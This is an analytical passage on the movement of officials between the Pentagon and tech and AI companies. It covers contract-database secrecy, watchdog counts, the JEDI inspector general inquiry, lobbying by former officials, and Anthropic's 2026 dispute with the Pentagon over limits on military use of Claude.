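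The login requirement came back in 2026, this time with an announcement. GSA's *FPDS.gov Decommissions on February 24, 2026* (2026) told users that the old search page would close and that searching on its replacement, SAM.gov, would require an account. GSA described the move as modernization and says its new system will cut costs. It pointed people who don't want an account to USASpending.gov, but that site omits Other Transaction Agreements, the kind of contract the Pentagon favors for AI. Anonymous readers have therefore lost their search page for these agreements.

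Poulson built his 2020 rankings from the old database's data feed, which outlasted the search page. *Contract Awards Data and Searching Now in SAM.gov* (2026), a notice last updated on August 11, scheduled the feed's retirement for later in fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30. GSA offers a replacement, though Poulson objects to its limits on how much data users can download. Anyone willing to register can still look up these contracts, so the restriction is much milder than deleting a record. Having to register matters most to people who don't want the government to know what they are looking at, such as an employee thinking of contacting a journalist.

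Others share Poulson's wider complaint about secrecy. The Brennan Center found that military AI has had "minimal transparency" and that basic facts about it are often hidden from Congress. The Intercept (2026) sued under the Freedom of Information Act over the contract at the center of Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon. Poulson goes further in Marketplace's *Contracts between Big Tech and the military can fly under the radar* (2020), saying that tech companies' subcontracts are "purposefully obscured". The Intercept's 2018 reporting supports this claim for Google's Maven work, as it found that Google had tried to conceal the contract by going through ECS Federal. The claim is less convincing as a general one, since companies also use resellers for ordinary software sales.

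#### Is the secrecy connected to job changes?

Poulson hints at a connection in his post on the deleted Maven records. Right after naming the CIA as an exempt agency, he mentions that its chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, had held the same post at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center when it led Maven. He doesn't claim that Mulchandani was involved in the deletion or offer any evidence that he was. Mulchandani also moved between two government posts, with no supplier involved.

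Poulson comes closest to showing a real link in the case of Paul Nakasone, who led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command before he joined OpenAI's board. Cyber Command later gave OpenAI a $3.5 million contract for training on AI platforms. Poulson called it the company's largest public payout from the federal government in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency*. He partly blames the disclosure rules for the lack of coverage. He asked OpenAI whether it had taken steps to prevent a conflict of interest, and the company didn't respond.

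The database's login requirement applies to every supplier, and nothing in his reporting suggests that anyone restricted access to protect Nakasone or OpenAI. The secrecy therefore looks like a separate problem that makes job moves harder to judge. Full access would only partly help, because a contract record wouldn't show whether Nakasone stayed out of the deal.

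## Does other evidence show that these moves change government decisions?

At least one Pentagon official steered business to a company while arranging a job there. Most of the other evidence is weaker. Watchdog groups have counted hundreds of moves without tracing their effects, and the most thorough inquiry into a tech contract found misconduct that didn't change who won.

### How common are the moves?

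In 2020, Poulson added a list of cases from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) to his database. POGO found that 36 senior officials left the Pentagon for defense firms in 2021. Some joined several firms, so POGO's *The Pentagon’s Revolving Door Keeps Spinning* reports 46 hires, half of them by contractors and most of the rest by consulting and lobbying firms. The contractors received more than $89 billion from the Pentagon that fiscal year, but this is weak evidence that the hires had an effect, because the total includes payments to companies such as Boeing that were already big suppliers.

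POGO counted only high-ranking people, and only those who went to contractors with at least $10 million a year in Pentagon contracts or to consulting and lobbying firms that serve big contractors, which leaves out many small startups. It also relied on news stories, press releases and social media posts, so it missed anyone whose new job wasn't announced. POGO cites a much higher count from the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. The office found that 14 weapons makers hired over 1,700 former senior and acquisition officials between 2014 and 2019. Part of the gap probably comes from the office's wider definition, which includes lower-ranking people who worked on purchasing.

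*Big Tech Sells War*, which three activist groups published in September 2021, is closer to Poulson's subject. According to DW's *Big Tech profited from war on terror* (2021), the groups found at least $44.5 billion in federal contracts for Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter since 2004. They took the data from Tech Inquiry, so their total isn't independent support for Poulson's work.

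The groups also found that hundreds of government employees had gone to work for these companies. One was Jared Cohen, who left the State Department and later founded Jigsaw, a Google unit that developed counterterrorism tools for social media. Another was Steve Pandelides, who spent more than 20 years at the FBI and became director of security at Amazon Web Services. The count combines very different jobs, and a security director may never deal with a federal buyer. The count also leaves out people who moved from tech companies into government.

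The newest count, the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), lists more than 100 senior Biden administration officials who went to AI companies. The group's researchers searched for former officials at these companies, judged their seniority by title and duties, and checked their careers against biographies and government records. They defined the industry broadly, including chipmakers, lobbying groups and investment firms, and counted people from every part of the executive branch. They left out Trump's officials because the group is worried about who will staff the next Democratic administration. The tracker therefore can't show whether one party's officials make these moves more often.

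OpenAI had hired 22 former Biden officials, Anthropic 14, Meta nine and Palantir three, according to the Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon special operations official, heads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Sasha Baker, who served at the Pentagon and the National Security Council, works on security policy at OpenAI. Anthropic hired three former National Security Council staffers, including Tarun Chhabra.

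The group argues that OpenAI's hires could give it "a leg up in defense contracting", but it doesn't name a contract that resulted from one. Its own numbers are a reason to be cautious about linking hires to contracts, because Palantir hired the fewest Biden officials of the four companies yet has very large contracts with the Pentagon and several other agencies.

### A proven case, and what clients pay for

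Darleen Druyun managed the Air Force's weapons buying from 1993 to 2002. She helped Boeing win billions of dollars in business while negotiating jobs there for her son-in-law and eventually herself, as POGO's *Brass Parachutes* recounts. In 2004 she pleaded guilty to conspiracy and was sentenced to nine months in prison. The Congressional Budget Office found that her deal for refueling aircraft would have overcharged taxpayers by nearly $5.7 billion. A study for the Pentagon's acquisition office identified eight more of her purchases that looked irregular.

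Druyun favored a future employer while in office, which is what Poulson fears. But POGO calls her case unusual and says the vast majority of people in its report broke no law.

A 2010 London School of Economics study, which POGO also cites, found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. Their skills hadn't changed, so clients had presumably been paying for the connection, which helps explain why companies want former officials. But the study covers Congress, not the Pentagon, and clients may pay for connections that turn out to be useless.

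### The JEDI investigation

The best-documented test involving tech companies is the JEDI cloud contract, which Microsoft won in 2019. That year Oracle, another bidder, wrote to the Pentagon's inspector general alleging that ethical misconduct by six former officials had affected the purchase, and three members of Congress also raised concerns. Several of the six had alleged ties to Amazon, which had also bid. A separate allegation concerned Stacy Cummings, a senior acquisition official who owned Microsoft stock.

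The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020) draws on more than 80 interviews and about 31 gigabytes of email. It confirmed misconduct by two of the seven people it investigated.

Deap Ubhi was a product manager at the Defense Digital Service, Chris Lynch's former team, and had worked for Amazon. In September 2017 he reopened job talks with Amazon without telling the Pentagon. He kept working on early JEDI tasks, including market research, and accepted Amazon's offer on October 27. He lied three times to Amazon and Pentagon officials about the talks. The inspector general found that he had broken purchasing and ethics rules, but that his part in JEDI was too brief and minor to give Amazon an advantage.

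While Microsoft was one of two companies still competing, Cummings took part in meetings about whether to change the purchase or continue with it. She owned Microsoft stock worth between $15,001 and $50,000. She had reported it on her disclosure form, but the rules required her to stay out of those meetings. The inspector general concluded that she didn't influence the award. Her violation came from owning stock, so it isn't a revolving-door case.

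Victor Gavin, a Navy official, told his supervisor that he was exploring a job at Amazon and withdrew from matters involving the company. He later went to an April 2018 meeting on JEDI strategy. An ethics attorney had said he could attend, but Gavin hadn't mentioned that he had already accepted Amazon's offer. The inspector general thought he should have stayed away but found no violation. Witnesses said he didn't discuss Amazon or its competitors at the meeting.

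The investigators did not substantiate the allegations against former Defense Secretary James Mattis and three others. Mattis had met leaders of Amazon, but also leaders of Microsoft, Google and Oracle.

Amazon hired two officials who had been involved with JEDI but still lost the contract. The officials could still have had an effect by helping shape the requirements in Amazon's favor, but the inspector general examined the requirements and found them reasonable. The investigators also established when Ubhi's job talks began and what he worked on in the meantime. Poulson's account of Joshua Marcuse's move to Google doesn't include either fact about Marcuse.

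Ubhi declined to be interviewed for the inquiry, on his lawyer's advice. The inspector general checked whether the Pentagon had followed the rules for choosing a supplier, but didn't judge the bids or say whether Microsoft deserved to win. In February 2020 a federal court had halted work on the contract, finding that Amazon was likely to show that the Pentagon had wrongly evaluated part of Microsoft's proposal.

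Amazon alleged that the White House had pressed the Pentagon not to choose it. Pentagon lawyers, citing presidential privilege, told several witnesses not to answer questions about their communications with the White House, so the inspector general couldn't determine the full extent of those communications. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, and it leaves more doubt about political pressure than about the officials who went to Amazon. The staff who chose Microsoft said they had felt no outside pressure, and White House officials didn't know who most of them were.

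### Former officials as advocates

Former officials can also use their reputations to support a company's cause. In *Intelligence Officials Secretly Paid by Big Tech to Fight Antitrust Reforms*, the journalist Lee Fang (2024) examined a 2022 letter to congressional leaders from three former Trump administration officials, including former national security adviser Robert O'Brien and former director of national intelligence John Ratcliffe. They warned that two antitrust bills would weaken American tech companies and that China would welcome the result.

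Tax records show that a trade group representing Amazon, Google, Apple and Meta paid O'Brien's consulting firm at least $1,012,500. The three men didn't disclose the payments in the letter, and the trade group cited O'Brien as if he were a neutral expert. Fang writes that tech lobbyists were paying all three at the time, although the payments he documents went to O'Brien's firm.

Both bills died, but it's hard to say how much the letter contributed. The trade group alone spent $77 million in 2022, and tech companies made quite different arguments to Democrats, about hate speech and communities of color. Fang's evidence is therefore much better at showing concealment than at showing that the letter affected the outcome. It also adds to Poulson's complaint that the defense industry uses China as a "cudgel" against reluctant tech companies, because here tech companies used China to protect themselves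 from regulation.

### The case for these moves, and the legal limits

Government needs people who know the technology it buys. The Defense Digital Service supplied technical expertise for JEDI, and a former Amazon employee such as Ubhi could know things about commercial cloud computing that career officials didn't. A ban on hiring from suppliers would have prevented his conflict of interest, but it would also have kept out his knowledge. Companies also need people who understand how security agencies work to build tools that those agencies can use safely.

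Some former officials also want to work on a problem rather than sell to old colleagues. James Baker led the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's in-house think tank on long-term trends, from 2015 until its temporary closure in 2025. He joined Anthropic in May 2026, while federal agencies were phasing out its products, so it is hard to see his hiring as a quick way to win Pentagon business. He said he wanted to study whether today's institutions can survive advanced AI, according to Washington Technology's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic*.

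The law restricts these moves without banning them. Former officials may not contact the government on behalf of a new employer about matters they handled in office. Depending on the matter and their role in it, the restriction lasts one year, two years or for life. For two years after certain officials leave, contractors may not knowingly pay them unless the officials have a written ethics opinion that allows it. A company that breaks this rule can lose its contract or its right to bid for others.

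People who move from industry into government also face rules. According to POGO, an amendment to the 2022 defense authorization law extended from one year to four the period in which new Pentagon officials from industry must stay out of matters where they have a conflict of interest. This rule matters for someone like Cameron Stanley, who went straight from Amazon to the CDAO.

The rules have several gaps:

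- A former official who may not contact an agency can still advise the colleagues who do. Sally Donnelly and Anthony DeMartino, two of the people cleared in the JEDI inquiry, were barred from lobbying but founded a consulting firm, which doesn't have to name its clients.
- Some limits cover only the official's old agency. Michele Pearce, formerly the Army's acting general counsel, could legally lobby the Air Force for defense contractors soon after leaving.
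- The Pentagon keeps a database of its ethics opinions but had never made it public when POGO wrote *Brass Parachutes*, and the inspector general had found it incomplete. Outsiders couldn't look up what the Pentagon had told a particular official to avoid.
- Resigning can put an official beyond discipline. Ubhi had already left, so the inspector general could only recommend a note in his file and a warning to the office that handles security clearances.

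These gaps help explain why Poulson so often has a job change and a contract but no evidence connecting them, though they don't show that a connection exists.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, should have had plenty of influence if hiring former officials reliably provided it. Besides hiring Biden alumni, the company set up an advisory council. ExecutiveBiz's *Anthropic Launches National Security & Public Sector Advisory Council* lists members including a former deputy director of the CIA, a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency and two former heads of the agency that looks after the nuclear arsenal. Another member was Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defense secretary who, as deputy secretary, had set up the steering group behind JEDI.

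Anthropic also had a lot of government business. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the CDAO gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. But that fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

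The Pentagon was concerned about its dependence on Claude, which until early 2026 was the only AI model authorized for classified work. After the January raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in it. Anthropic called the question routine. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, worried that the software might refuse to work in the middle of an operation, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026).

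On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The label is meant for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism and blocked Trump's government-wide ban. But in September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

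On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of military contracts. The administration isn't united on the company, as Curi (2026) reported in September in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*.

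Anthropic's access and outside support did not persuade the Pentagon to accept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Michael for three months and met Hegseth in person. Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former security officials filed briefs supporting the company. OpenAI, which had hired even more Biden officials, reached an agreement for classified work. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers never raised such concerns, which suggests that a company's terms mattered more than whom it had hired.

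Still, Anthropic's defeat doesn't show that such hires are useless. Officials who served Biden may have little influence with Trump's appointees, although Shanahan had served in Trump's first administration. A public fight involving the president is also very different from a routine purchase, where a call from a former colleague might help without anyone noticing. If Anthropic's recruits did help it, they more likely did so in securing the $200 million agreement than in the dispute that followed. Lin records that agreement in her order but doesn't explain how the CDAO came to choose Anthropic.
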